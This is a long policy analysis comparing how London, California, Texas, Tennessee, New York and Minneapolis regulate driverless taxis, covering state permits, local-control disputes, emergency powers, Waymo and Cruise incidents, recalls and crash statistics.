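The strongest reason for the British division of powers is expertise. Few councils could test driving software, and a carmaker should not have to prove to each of them that the same braking system is safe. Whether a district has room for several hundred more cars is a local question that a council can answer without knowing how the software works. Britain sets a uniform technical standard but lets each city decide on the service, whereas Texas used uniformity as a reason to take every power over the service from its cities.

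The two questions overlap, though. The committee heard about hesitant cars, unexpected manoeuvres and poor interactions with emergency services. A robotaxi that stops in front of an ambulance has a software fault and also blocks a London street. Under the guidance, local authorities need not assess whether a vehicle drives safely, but the Act sets no criteria for consent, so TfL could probably refuse over such incidents if it gave written reasons. If the cars behaved well during the application and badly afterwards, however, TfL could only ask DVSA to act.

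TfL would keep some influence over Uber, which needs a private hire licence for its tens of thousands of human drivers and so has a reason to stay on good terms with the city. Waymo has no such drivers in London, so once it had a permit, TfL would have little to threaten it with except refusing to let it add more cars.

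## Robotaxis in California: state permits over city objections

Unlike London, California's cities cannot refuse a driverless taxi service before it starts. A robotaxi company needs permission from two state agencies, and a city can only send those agencies its comments. This applies even to San Francisco, where most of the state's driverless testing and passenger service has taken place.

### Two agencies, two permits

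The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether a driverless car may use public roads. The manufacturer applies for a deployment permit and describes the car's "operational design domain", meaning the places, road types and weather in which it can drive itself. The DMV grants the permit if it is satisfied that the car poses no unreasonable risk of accident, death or injury. The manufacturer must apply again before adding new areas.

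The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which took over regulation of ride-hailing in 2013, decides whether a robotaxi company may charge passengers. According to its *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026), a robotaxi operator needs a charter-party permit, as limousine firms do, but does not count as a transportation network company (TNC). A driverless operator must also hold a DMV permit, insure its cars and submit a passenger safety plan. The plan covers much of what a driver would otherwise do. In it, the company explains, for example, how passengers will find the right car, how they can reach staff during the ride and what happens if someone outside threatens them.

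The two approvals can come months apart. In the summer of 2026, Waymo was giving free rides in the Ojai, a new Chinese-made car. The DMV had approved the car the previous November but the CPUC had not, so Waymo could carry passengers but not charge them, according to Ars Technica's *Free Waymo rides in California?* (2026).

Cities, like anyone else, may protest an application to the CPUC within 20 days, but only on six grounds, such as an error in the company's data or a conflict with an existing order. They may not protest on policy grounds if the CPUC's rules already allow what the company wants. Waymo argues that the agency considered giving cities a veto when it wrote those rules in 2020, and declined because a veto would produce a patchwork of local regulation. Uber's supporters in Texas had also argued against a patchwork of local rules.

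By August 2026 the CPUC had ruled on four applications from Waymo:

| Area | Applied | Approved | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco and part of San Mateo County | 12 December 2022 | 10 August 2023 | 241 |
| Parts of Los Angeles, more of the San Francisco Peninsula | 19 January 2024 | 1 March 2024 | 42 |
| More of the Peninsula, including San José | 26 March 2025 | 19 May 2025 | 54 |
| More of Northern and Southern California, and the Ojai | 28 January 2026 | 14 August 2026 | 198 |

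The commissioners decided only the San Francisco application. Staff approved the other three, because the CPUC treats an expansion as a revision of the passenger safety plan. Several objectors asked the commissioners to review the Los Angeles approval, and the commissioners upheld it in June 2024. So the debate about whether driverless taxis should carry paying passengers took place once, over San Francisco, and was not repeated when Waymo wanted to enter Los Angeles, a much larger city.

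### San Francisco's complaints and the 2023 vote

San Francisco's county transportation authority asked the CPUC in January 2023 to reject Waymo's application to charge for rides throughout the city. Its evidence came largely from 911 calls. Some cars had stopped in traffic lanes, for anywhere from several light changes to hours, and others had driven erratically. The reports clustered downtown, on bus and cycle routes, and on the 12% of streets where more than 68% of severe and fatal crashes occur. That pattern may partly reflect where the cars drove and where people could see them.

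The authority thought it was hearing about only a fraction of the stops, since most reports came late at night, when few people were around, and many people would not think to call 911 about a stationary car. As with ride-hailing, it did not have the operators' records. The DMV knew of these stops only from social media and news reports, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a background paper for a legislative hearing.

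The city's fire department also complained that robotaxis blocked its engines and drove into emergency scenes. On 10 August 2023 the CPUC nevertheless approved Waymo's application and let Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, charge for rides at all hours.

The complaints did not fit well under either permit. The DMV considers whether a car is likely to crash or hurt someone, and the CPUC considers mainly whether passengers will be safe. But a robotaxi that delays a fire engine may harm someone several streets away.

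Within days of the vote, Cruise cars blocked emergency crews and stalled at junctions, and one collided with a fire engine. The DMV could formally sanction the company only by suspending or revoking its permit, which would have ended its driverless service. Instead, it persuaded Cruise to halve its fleet.

### The Cruise crash

On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, knocked her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi and fled. The robotaxi stopped, then started moving again and dragged her 20 feet. DMV officials said the video Cruise had shown them ended before the dragging.

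The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, and the company never got them back. In November 2024 Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report about the crash. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business late that year, and in February 2025 the company confirmed that it would not return. General Motors still uses the technology in its driver-assistance system.

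It is uncertain whether Cruise would have lost its permits over the crash alone. A human driver caused the first collision, and in August the DMV had let Cruise keep operating with a smaller fleet after a series of incidents. But in 2021 the DMV promptly withdrew Pony.ai's driverless permit after one of its test cars hit a road divider and a sign. Tiny rounding errors had made the software falsely detect that the car was in the wrong place and shut down, and the car crashed within 2.5 seconds. The later recall covered only three cars, and it is probably easier for a regulator to stop three test cars than a service that thousands of people use.

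The missing video made the Cruise case worse, and the same problem applies to AI agents. The DMV does not drive the cars or inspect all their code, so it relies on the company to report what they did. Uber's Greyball had also shown officials a false picture of its service, but they could compare the app with what they saw on the street. After the Cruise crash, the best record of what had happened came from the car's own cameras.

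### The local-control bill and AB 1777

In January 2024, state senator Dave Cortese introduced SB 915, a bill that would have let local governments regulate driverless vehicles. San Francisco formally supported it, according to the Teamsters (2024), a union that represents drivers and campaigned for the bill. Los Angeles passed resolutions in favour of more authority for the city, according to its transportation department, LADOT (2025). The bill did not become law.

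The legislature instead passed AB 1777, by Assembly member Phil Ting, in response to complaints from San Francisco's public safety officials. It requires robotaxi companies to run a dedicated phone line for emergency services and fit certain cars with a two-way voice link. Remote staff must be able to immobilise a car, and an emergency official may move one or direct it to move. Officials may also tell a company to keep its cars out of an area, and police may issue a notice when a car breaks a traffic law.

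AB 1777 gives firefighters and police officers ways to deal with a robotaxi that is causing trouble, but it gives city councils no say in how many robotaxis operate or which districts they serve. SB 915's supporters had wanted councils to have one.

A power cut in San Francisco showed the need for the telephone line before the requirement took effect. On 20 December 2025 it put out traffic signals across much of the city, and Waymo's cars stopped for two minutes or more 1,593 times. Emergency dispatchers called the company 31 times to get cars moved, and Waymo kept one dispatcher on hold for 53 minutes. Mayor Daniel Lurie, who could not revoke Waymo's permits, eventually called its chief executive and demanded that the company clear its cars from the streets. Waymo later updated its software to handle dead signals better.

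### The April 2026 rules

The California DMV adopted new regulations on 28 April 2026, 20 months after it published the first draft. The regulations implement AB 1777 and give the agency several powers it lacked in the Cruise case. The DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) calls the regulations the most comprehensive in the country.

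A company must now test a car-sized vehicle for 50,000 miles with a safety driver, then for another 50,000 miles without one, before it applies to serve the public. Heavy vehicles, which California had previously banned from driving themselves, must cover 500,000 miles at each stage. The distance for cars is a weak test. American drivers have about two police-recorded crashes per million miles, so an ordinary driver would have roughly a 90% chance of covering 50,000 miles without one. Testing over that distance will reveal a system that is far worse than a human driver, but it cannot show that a system is better.

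More therefore depends on the safety case, which every applicant must also prepare. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The DMV wants it to cover the hardware, the software and the company's operations, such as its remote staff. The company writes the argument, so its value depends on whether the DMV has people who can find its flaws.

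#### Traffic notices

An officer who sees a robotaxi run a red light can now issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" to the manufacturer. The officer leaves the notice in the car with its registration and insurance papers. The manufacturer then has 72 hours to pass it to the DMV, or 24 hours if the officer thought the car was putting people in danger. The DMV can then ask for video and for data on the car's speed, braking and steering.

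This process depends on the company to report its own offences. Police do not have to send the DMV a copy, and the Assembly's paper finds no clear way for police to check that the notice arrived. After the dispute over Cruise's video, having police send the DMV a copy directly would have been an easy precaution. The rules also set no penalty. A human driver who collects enough tickets pays fines and eventually loses the licence, but nobody has said how many notices would lead to a penalty for a robotaxi company.

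#### Targeted limits

The DMV now has formal sanctions short of suspending a permit. It can cut a company's fleet, keep its cars out of particular areas or off certain types of road, limit their speed or the weather and hours in which they drive, or require a human on board. The company can ask the DMV to lift a restriction by submitting data on how it has fixed the problem. These sanctions formalise what the DMV had negotiated with Cruise in August 2023.

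Smaller sanctions should make the DMV more willing to act. According to the Assembly's paper, by June 2026 the DMV had acted against only two manufacturers, Pony.ai and Cruise, since it began allowing tests.

#### Emergency zones

Local officials gained one power of their own, which is to close an area to a company's cars in an emergency by sending the company an electronic message. The company must direct any cars inside to leave within two minutes of receiving the message, and must send no more in until the incident is over.

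A city fire department can now order a whole fleet out of a neighbourhood without first asking a state agency, which it could not do in 2023. The power lasts only as long as the incident, and only the DMV can punish a company that ignores the order. The order also works only on cars that can still drive, so it would have done little about the robotaxis that stalled at dead traffic lights in December, when the city needed tow trucks or someone at Waymo to answer the phone. Since July, companies have had to answer emergency officials' calls within 30 seconds.

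#### Reports and remote staff

The old rules required companies to send the DMV crash reports and records of "disengagements" (when the software hands control back or a human takes over) only while they were testing. Crash reports still reached the DMV after a company began to serve the public, though the rules no longer required them. The new rules require crash reports at every stage, in the federal format, even if the federal government stops asking for them.

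The DMV has dropped disengagement reports and now collects data on system failures, hard braking during tests, total mileage and "immobilisations", in which a car stops in a live traffic lane and a human has to retrieve or drive it. For each immobilisation, the company must report how long the car was stuck, whether it blocked an emergency vehicle or stood on rail tracks, and whether other cars in its fleet got stuck at the same time. San Francisco had tried to piece together this information from 911 calls. But the reports go to the DMV, so the city will depend on what a state agency chooses to pass on, as it has for ten years with ride-hailing data.

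The DMV also regulates the people who help the cars remotely. A remote driver steers the car, while a remote assistant only advises it, for instance on how to get round an obstruction. Both need a driving licence, but it can be a foreign one, so companies can base these staff overseas. California limits taxi and ride-hailing drivers to 12 hours of driving in any 24. It sets no such limit for remote drivers of robotaxis, which is hard to justify because working remotely does not make a tired driver safer.

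### San Diego's objections

Waymo was meanwhile preparing to enter San Diego. In January 2026 the board of the Metropolitan Transit System, which runs the region's buses and trolleys and regulates its taxis, voted 12–1 to oppose driverless services without local oversight, the Times of San Diego (2026) reported. The agency then protested to the CPUC, fearing that stalled cars would block bus routes and trolley tracks, as they had blocked San Francisco's streets during the December power cut. It also expected robotaxis to damage the taxi trade, and it wanted cities and counties to have a say in whether robotaxis came to them.

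CPUC staff ruled that none of these was a valid ground for protest. They said that the DMV handles road safety, and that the effect on taxis and the question of local control belonged in a separate, open CPUC proceeding on driverless vehicle policy. On 14 August they approved Waymo's plan for Sacramento and San Diego, according to CBS News' *Waymo approved to start rides in Sacramento, San Diego* (2026). Twenty-nine organisations and individuals had written in support, including chambers of commerce, groups for blind people and Mothers Against Drunk Driving.

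The protests may still have had some effect. In May, staff asked Waymo for more information on how it keeps unaccompanied children out of its cars and protects riders during "operational disruptions". The power cut, which the transit agency had raised in February, was an obvious reason to ask. Nobody protested against Waymo's answer.

Neither state agency has to consider how much traffic a city can handle. Waymo drove 61.5 million miles in California between 2023 and September 2025 but carried passengers for only 32.3 million of them, so its cars were empty for nearly half the distance. New York's pay formula assumes that ride-hailing cars run empty for about 31% of their distance. Some of Waymo's empty miles were probably tests, so its service is probably more efficient than its total mileage suggests. New York's taxi commission can limit licences in response to empty cars, but California's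 DMV can cut a fleet only on safety grounds.

San Diego's city council voted unanimously on 14 September to urge state leaders to let cities decide whether and how driverless cars may operate, as Voice of San Diego's *City Council Wants a Say on Waymo* (2026) reported. The resolution also asked for local control over the deployment of artificial intelligence, according to Giraudet (2026), in *San Diego City Council passes resolution to regulate Waymo and autonomous vehicles*. The resolution is only a request, and any change would have to come from the legislature or the state agencies.

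### The freeway ban

Waymo began offering freeway trips in Los Angeles in November 2025. On 18 May 2026, several of its cars drove into freeway construction zones in the Bay Area. *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall* (Barmann, 2026) quotes a post by one passenger, who wrote that his car had gone through cones, swerved around trucks and sped away from the police.

Waymo stopped freeway rides in Los Angeles, San Francisco, Phoenix and Miami. In June it recalled nearly 4,000 cars to update their software and told federal regulators that its cars had entered closed work zones more than a dozen times. Freeway service resumed from 29 July, according to *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (Holt, 2026).

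The fix lasted a little over three months. On 5 November three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280, and an officer had to swerve in front of it to slow it down, according to Potter in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

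On 11 November the DMV barred Waymo from operating or testing driverless cars on any California freeway. It called the company's freeway driving "an imminent hazard to public safety" because the cars kept entering zones where people and machinery were working. Jonathan Groveman, a DMV spokesman, told KQED that the new incidents came after earlier restrictions and corrective measures (*'Hazard to Public Safety'*, 2026). The order did not become public until 17 November, so for six days passengers and city officials did not know why Waymo's routes had changed.

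Waymo must show that its cars can detect and respond safely to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards before it can resume freeway service, according to MyNewsLA's *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). The DMV has set no timetable. As of early December, there were no reports that the DMV had lifted the ban.

The April rules had made this sort of limited sanction possible. Waymo kept running on ordinary streets, where it still provided most of its half a million weekly trips nationwide.

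Outside California, Waymo also suspended freeway trips in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, the only other areas where it offered them. Waymo serves 13 areas according to Aguilar Prieto's *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (2026), and 15 according to Potter. The DMV has no authority in Arizona, Florida or Texas, but the cars there run on much the same software, so it would have been hard for Waymo to explain why they could handle roadworks in Austin after failing in Burlingame. Uber faced no such pressure to change how it checked drivers elsewhere when it left Austin in 2016. But Waymo acted voluntarily, and a company that cared less about its reputation might have kept going in the other states.

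Murga (2026) reported in *Push for local control of driverless vehicles continues* that San Diego transport officials cited the ban and an incident at a trolley station when they renewed their call for local control. The ban is rather poor evidence for their case, because the incidents behind it took place on state-run highways and a state agency acted on them within a week. The trolley incident is better evidence, because the transit agency had warned the CPUC in February about blocked tracks, and its staff had replied that this was a matter for the DMV.

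### Waymo's crash figures

Waymo says its cars, when driving with nobody behind the wheel, have had 95% fewer serious crashes and 82% fewer crashes causing an injury than human drivers would have had over the same distance. About 40,000 people die on American roads each year, so if these figures are even roughly right, replacing human drivers with Waymo's software would prevent many deaths and injuries.

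Waymo's researchers divide the number of crashes the company must report to federal regulators by the miles its cars have driven, then compare that rate with an estimate of how often human drivers crash on similar streets in the same cities. The count of Waymo's crashes is probably quite accurate, because the company has to report even minor ones. The human rate is less certain, because many drivers never report small collisions to the police and the researchers have to estimate how many are missing. This adjustment matters less for serious crashes, which police nearly always record, but those are also rare, so the 95% figure is based on far fewer crashes.

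Deaths are rarer still, at about 1.2 per 100 million miles driven in the United States. At that rate, human drivers would average fewer than one death over the 61.5 million miles that Waymo drove in California up to September 2025. A record with no deaths over that distance would therefore not show that the software was better than human drivers at avoiding fatal crashes.

Federal totals for the whole industry don't settle the matter, because they combine companies with very different records, do not show who was at fault and leave out the miles driven. Companies have reported 218 injury crashes and two deaths since 2021, and 183 of the injury crashes caused only minor injuries. Fault can be hard to judge even in a simple collision. In 58% of the crashes that companies reported to the DMV between 2018 and 2022, one vehicle rear-ended another. The driver behind usually seems to be at fault,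 but federal regulators investigated Cruise in 2023 because its cars were braking too hard without good reason, and closed the case only after a software recall.

Waymo's figures are also only indirectly relevant to the dispute over freeways. Its published comparisons up to 2025 covered ordinary streets, where nearly all of its driving had taken place. The November incidents caused no collisions or injuries, so they would not count as crashes in its record, and neither would a robotaxi blocking a fire engine. An average can also hide a weakness that every car in the fleet shares. Three Waymo cars made the same mistake at the same closure on the same day, which three human drivers would be unlikely to do.

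The DMV could measure that weakness directly. It knows of more than a dozen incursions before the recall and at least one closure that three cars entered afterwards. To calculate a failure rate, it would also need to know how many closures the cars handled correctly before and after the June update.

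## Robotaxis in Texas, Tennessee, New York and Minneapolis

California's cities can at least protest to a state agency that examines robotaxi companies before they carry paying passengers. In 2017, Texas barred its own agencies and its cities from regulating driverless cars. Tennessee opened its roads to them the same year and does not let its cities ban them. Both states acted before they had robotaxi services. New York and Minnesota passed no such laws, and Waymo has not yet carried a paying passenger in New York City or Minneapolis.

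### Texas: from no permit to a state authorisation

Texas's 2017 law made one short chapter of the state's transport code the only law on how driverless cars operate, including as taxis. No city or state agency could impose a "franchise or other regulation" on them. The car needed no licensed human operator, and the law treated the owner of the driving system as the driver for traffic tickets. A company could therefore start a service in Austin without any government examining its software.

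Texas added a state permit in 2025 through Senate Bill 2807. Since 28 May 2026, a company that carries passengers or goods without a human driver has needed authorisation from the Texas Department of Motor Vehicles (TxDMV). Most of the enacted text is about driverless vehicles, but the sponsor's statement of purpose in the Senate Research Center's analysis of the bill covers only safety equipment in lorries and whether that equipment makes contract drivers count as employees.

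The authorisation is easy to get. According to TxDMV's *Automated Vehicles Regulatory Program*, an applicant states in writing that its vehicles are insured, carry a recording device, can obey traffic law and can stop safely if the software fails. It must also give the state police a plan telling emergency crews how to deal with the vehicles. By late February, Texas DPS's *Connected Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) listed 18 such plans, including ones from Waymo, Tesla and Zoox. TxDMV must approve any application that meets the rules. It charges no fee, and the authorisation never expires. Unlike California, Texas does not require 100,000 test miles or a safety case.

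The 2025 law lifted the ban on regulation by state agencies but kept the ban on regulation by cities. It also classifies robotaxi companies as transportation network companies (TNCs), so they fall under House Bill 100, the law that voided Austin's ride-hailing ordinance. Austin therefore cannot license a robotaxi company or cap its fleet, and it can obtain trip records only if the company agrees. Local police can still enforce traffic law and ticket the company for violations.

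TxDMV can suspend a company immediately for failing to update its documents, but it must follow a longer process if a car is unsafe. The department must first send a notice and allow a reasonable time for correction, and the company can end the matter by fixing the problem and certifying that it has done so. Otherwise TxDMV issues a decision. The company has ten days to ask for a review, and the department has ten more to complete it. A suspension or restriction takes effect only after that. The company can still ask for a hearing, and it gets its authorisation back automatically if the hearing does not happen within about 60 days.

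California's DMV barred Waymo from freeways within a week of the incidents that prompted the order. In Texas, the same restriction could take 20 days from the department's decision, on top of the time allowed for correction.

### The school-bus dispute in Austin

Texas drivers must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or has extended its stop arm, a sign that swings out from the side. The Austin Independent School District, a local government separate from the city, has cameras on every bus to catch drivers who don't. These cameras gave the district video, whereas San Francisco had to piece together robotaxi stoppages from 911 calls.

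On 20 November 2025, the Austin school district's lawyers wrote to Waymo that its cars had illegally passed stopped school buses 19 times since the school year began, or about 1.5 times a week. In one case, a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. Waymo had told the district on 5 November that software updates were in place to solve the problem, but five of the 19 violations came after that. Austin ISD (2025) demanded that Waymo stop operating from 5:20 to 9:30 in the morning and from 3 to 7 in the afternoon until it could guarantee that its cars would obey the law.

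Waymo explained the fault in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator. Waymo's software is designed to keep its cars from obstructing buses and other priority vehicles. After a car stopped for a school bus, the software would classify the car as an obstruction, and the car would drive on. The feature already existed, but a release dated 20 August had changed how the software predicted other road users' behaviour, and the new predictions triggered the feature at the wrong time. Waymo's engineers identified the cause in October. The company decided on an urgent fix on 30 October and had installed it in all 3,067 affected cars by 17 November.

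Waymo linked only 12 traffic citations to this fault, which suggests that some of the Austin violations had another cause.

Waymo refused to halt operations around schools, and the district reported another violation on 1 December, according to Claims Journal's *NHTSA Probing Reports of Waymos Illegally Passing School Buses 19 Times* (2025). NHTSA, the federal regulator, seems to have had more influence than the district. It opened an investigation on 17 October, 13 days before Waymo decided on the fix. On 24 November Tanya Topka, who runs NHTSA's defects office, emailed Waymo to ask whether it had stopped operating at the times the district had named and whether it would file a recall (Topka, 2025). Waymo's safety board decided on a recall eight days later.

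The recall did not change how the cars drove, because every affected car already had the update. It was useful mainly because, in a public document, Waymo told NHTSA, a federal agency, what had gone wrong and that it had fixed the problem, a claim the agency could check later.

On 12 January 2026 a Waymo car stopped correctly for an Austin school bus and prompted a remote worker to say whether the bus had its signals on. The worker, who was in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles passed the bus, according to *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but can only make recommendations. The November update could not have prevented this incident, because the final mistake was a person's. The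 incident is a good reason to regulate remote staff, as California now does.

By mid-January the district had counted 24 violations, according to Ekbatani's *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* (2026), or 23 according to Education Week (2026). Five more violations between 20 November and mid-January is roughly one per school week, allowing for the holidays, which is only slightly better than 1.5 a week.

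In November 2026, NHTSA reopened the question of whether the recall had worked, with a query covering 2,895 cars. The agency said most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo finished installing the update, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). At least 14 of the Austin district's first 24 incidents happened before the installation was finished, so NHTSA has probably counted later cases or cases elsewhere. Schools in Atlanta had recorded six incidents. Waymo says it has had no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), although schools were closed for part of that time.

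Human drivers in Austin also pass school buses often. NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show* reported that the district had mailed more than 6,700 citations to all drivers since August 2025, so Waymo accounted for about 0.3% of them. That is worse than average only if Waymo did less than 0.3% of the driving near school buses, and neither side has published that share. The stronger complaint is that Waymo's violations continued, while School Transportation News reported a fall in repeat offenders in the district. A fine may teach one driver to stop, but fining Waymo prevents further violations only if its engineers change the software, or the instructions for remote staff, for the whole fleet.

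The new Texas permit would have helped the district only a little, because Waymo would first have had a chance to correct the problem. TxDMV can now restrict a company's operations, for example during school hours. The agency says it is unlikely to act unless a car's operation could cause serious injury or death, and driving past a child in the road seems to meet that test. But in November 2025 Waymo could have certified its update, and TxDMV would have had to show that the update had failed before going further.

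### Tennessee and Nashville

Tennessee's Automated Vehicles Act of 2017 lets a car operate with nobody inside if it can obey traffic law, can bring itself to a safe stop, and is insured. The driving system counts as the driver. The act created no permit like the one Texas now requires, so the state has none to suspend. A 2015 law stops cities from banning a car solely because it can drive itself. When Waymo and Lyft announced in September 2025 that they would bring robotaxis to Nashville, the city could not have refused them.

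Nashville still controls matters that affect every driver. Its police can enforce traffic law, and the city can close a street for an event or a fire and decide who may stop at a busy kerb. A rule for every vehicle stopping on Broadway is on much safer legal ground than one aimed at driverless cars. Nashville can also ask a robotaxi company for trip data or a direct phone line to its staff, but it has little to offer in return. Its best bargaining tool may be goodwill, since the company needs the city's firefighters and police to know how to handle its cars.

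### New York: two governments that can both refuse

A driverless taxi service in New York City would need permission from the state and from the city. State law lets companies test self-driving cars only with a permit and a licensed person at the wheel. The city's transportation department requires its own testing permit, which it gave Waymo in August 2025 for up to eight cars in Manhattan and downtown Brooklyn. Neither permit allows paid rides. The Taxi and Limousine Commission would have to license the car, the dispatch base and the driver for those, and a driverless car could not meet the last requirement because it has no driver.

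In her January 2026 budget, Governor Kathy Hochul proposed legalising commercial robotaxi pilots across New York State except in New York City, but she withdrew the plan a month later. *New York City has defeated Waymo* (Popa, 2026), which draws on *New York Times* reporting, attributes Waymo's exclusion from the city to opposition from labour unions, an influential taxi lobby and local politicians, including Mayor Zohran Mamdani.

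The title of that article gives the city's opponents slightly too much credit, since Hochul's plan would have opened places like Buffalo and Albany to Waymo, but not New York City. Taxi and ride-hailing drivers in the city still had good reason to resist it. Once robotaxis were running elsewhere in the state, the legislature could have amended the law to allow them in the city, as it still could with its 2017 ride-hailing law.

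Uber had mobilised its New York passengers against the 2015 cap, but Waymo also had no passengers there to mobilise. Uber could start as a licensed car service under existing rules, while Waymo could not because state law required a person at the wheel. New Yorkers who might prefer a robotaxi had never been able to use one at home, while drivers could easily see what they stood to lose.

The city has a financial interest too, because it guarantees the medallion loans in its debt relief programme. If robotaxis reduced medallion prices further or cut cab drivers' earnings, more borrowers might default, and taxpayers would have to pay.

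### Minneapolis: a person in every driverless car

Minnesota has no specific rules on driverless cars. Its traffic laws are written for a driver who can take responsibility after a crash. For now, Waymo tests in Minneapolis with people behind the wheel. A state task force created in 2019 recommended last year that Minnesota allow driverless cars under new regulations. In the spring of 2026, legislators of both parties agreed that the state needed rules, but their bills failed over disagreements about safety and the local economy. According to MPR News' *Minneapolis City Council to vote on robotaxi regulation Thursday* (2026), it is unclear whether cities have the legal authority to act instead.

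The Minneapolis council still tried to require a human monitor, with a driving licence and paid at least the minimum wage, in every robotaxi. Its ordinance would also have required companies to hold a city licence, as MPR News' *As Waymo test-driving continues, Minneapolis considers autonomous vehicle restrictions* (2026) reported. The rules would have started in October 2027. Robin Wonsley, one of the council members behind the ordinance, called it basic protection while the city worked on fuller rules. Waymo called it "a de facto ban".

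The Minneapolis City Council passed the ordinance on 1 October 2026 with seven of its 13 members in favour. Mayor Jacob Frey vetoed it and explained his decision on television the next day (Longworth, 2026, *Minneapolis Mayor on robotaxi regulation veto*). On 15 October the council voted 7–5 in favour of overriding him (CBS News, *Minneapolis City Council fails to override mayor's veto on driverless vehicle ordinance*), but it needed nine votes, so the veto stood. Supporters told MPR News that they would try again (*Minneapolis City Council fails to override mayoral veto of autonomous rideshare rules*, 2026).

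Frey's office had called the ordinance "a back door ban" that would tempt the state to override the city, MPR News reported. The state had overridden the city in 2024, after the council passed a minimum pay rate for ride-hailing drivers over Frey's veto. Uber and Lyft threatened to leave the city, and the legislature replaced the city's rate with a statewide one that cities cannot change. The robotaxi ordinance never took effect, so the state did not have to respond. The legislature's next regular session begins in January 2027.

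It is harder than Frey suggested to predict whether the state would have overridden the city. In 2024, two companies that many residents used every day were about to leave, but Waymo has no customers in Minneapolis yet, so its absence would not immediately inconvenience anyone. Still, Waymo wants a state law even without a city ban, because the current uncertainty also stops it from launching. A city ban might have given legislators a reason to finish that law.

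Council members argued for the monitor on grounds of both safety and jobs, and jobs were probably the bigger reason. Thousands of ride-hailing drivers could lose work, and Jamal Osman, another council member, said that money spent on Waymo rides would go "back to Silicon Valley". In neighbouring St. Paul, council member Hwa Jeong Kim cited an estimate that ride-hailing drivers generate $561 million a year in economic output across Minnesota. The loss from robotaxis would be smaller than that, because some drivers would find other work and passengers who paid less for rides would spend the difference on something else.

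London's Wayve trial also keeps a person behind the wheel, but Britain has not approved Wayve's software for driverless use. Minneapolis would have required the same of a company that already runs cars with no one inside in more than a dozen places.

St. Paul chose a slower approach, and on 14 October its council asked the city's planning commission to study driverless cars and suggest rules on safety, data-sharing and worker protection. Council president Rebecca Noecker said the city had more "breathing room" because no company was about to launch there, according to MPR News' *St. Paul council members join Minneapolis in push for regulating driverless rideshare* (2026). She did not rule out human monitors.

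### Uber's proposal in New Jersey

Robotaxis have also changed the companies' interests. In July 2026 *WIRED* reported that an Uber lobbyist had circulated draft wording for New Jersey that would require human drivers to complete 85% of the rides on any platform that offered driverless ones, for three years. The pending bill did not include this wording. eWeek's *Uber and Waymo Push Competing Visions for Federal Robotaxi Rules* (2026) points out that it could keep out companies that run their own robotaxi app. Waymo's app would not meet the quota, while Uber, which has no self-driving technology of its own, has enough human drivers to meet it easily.

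Uber spent years fighting local rules that protected taxi drivers, and it now has a commercial reason to support a rule that protects its own drivers. This could help unions find allies in state legislatures, but they might not like the terms, because an 85% quota that expires after three years gives drivers much less than a permanent monitor in each car.

The Washington, D.C., council held a hearing on 13 July on a proposal to allow commercial driverless service. It did not expect to vote before the autumn.

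### Who holds which power

| Power | Austin | Nashville | New York City | Minneapolis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entry | State must approve a complete application | State law admits driverless cars | State and city can each refuse | No state rules; city's authority unclear |
| Conditions | State sets them; city can enforce traffic law | State sets them; city can enforce traffic law | City sets them for all taxis and car services | None specific to driverless cars |
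| Data | City needs the company's consent | City can ask | City can demand trip records as a licence condition | City can ask; St. Paul is studying a mandate |
| Shutdown | State, after time for correction | No state permit to suspend | City can suspend or revoke licences | No permit to suspend |

New York City's advantage is that it had licensing powers long before robotaxis existed, while Minneapolis needed a new law and could not pass it over a veto. Minneapolis also shows that the lack of a state law can keep a robotaxi company out for a while. Uber would probably have launched despite the legal uncertainty and argued about it afterwards. But Uber's drivers owned the cars and could be ticketed first, whereas Waymo owns its fleet and would face the legal risk itself.

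The 2017 laws in Texas and Tennessee were therefore more important than they may have looked at the time. They settled the uncertainty in the companies' favour before any local taxi driver, parent or fire chief had seen a robotaxi, so few people had a reason to object. By the time the Austin school district had a specific complaint, the city had already lost the powers that might have helped.

### The costs to residents

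The harm that Austin could not prevent has so far been mostly risk and delay. No child was hurt in the violations there, and Waymo reported no collisions from the fault that led to its recall. In March 2026, a Waymo car blocked an ambulance on its way to a downtown mass shooting in which a gunman killed three people and injured 15. The ambulance driver had to find another route, though The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that the encounter was not a significant hindrance.

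The lack of local power may also have made the dispute harder to settle. Waymo had little reason to negotiate with a district that could not force it to act. The district asked Waymo to stop operating for more than eight hours of every school day, including both rush hours. An authority that could suspend a permit might have settled for less, such as keeping the cars off bus routes while children were boarding, or having a person in each car until the fix had worked for a month.

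Blocking robotaxis may deny residents safer streets. If Waymo's comparison with human drivers is roughly right, its cars have about 82% fewer injury crashes, although that figure would need testing in New York's traffic and Minnesota's winters. The loss is probably small so far, because Waymo provides about 500,000 paid rides a week in all its cities, or roughly 71,000 a day. New York's taxis and ride-hailing cars provide about a million a day, so Waymo would replace only about 7% of them even if it moved its whole national service there. But the company reportedly plans to expand its fleet fivefold, to 20,000 cars, and the loss from keeping it out will rise as it grows.

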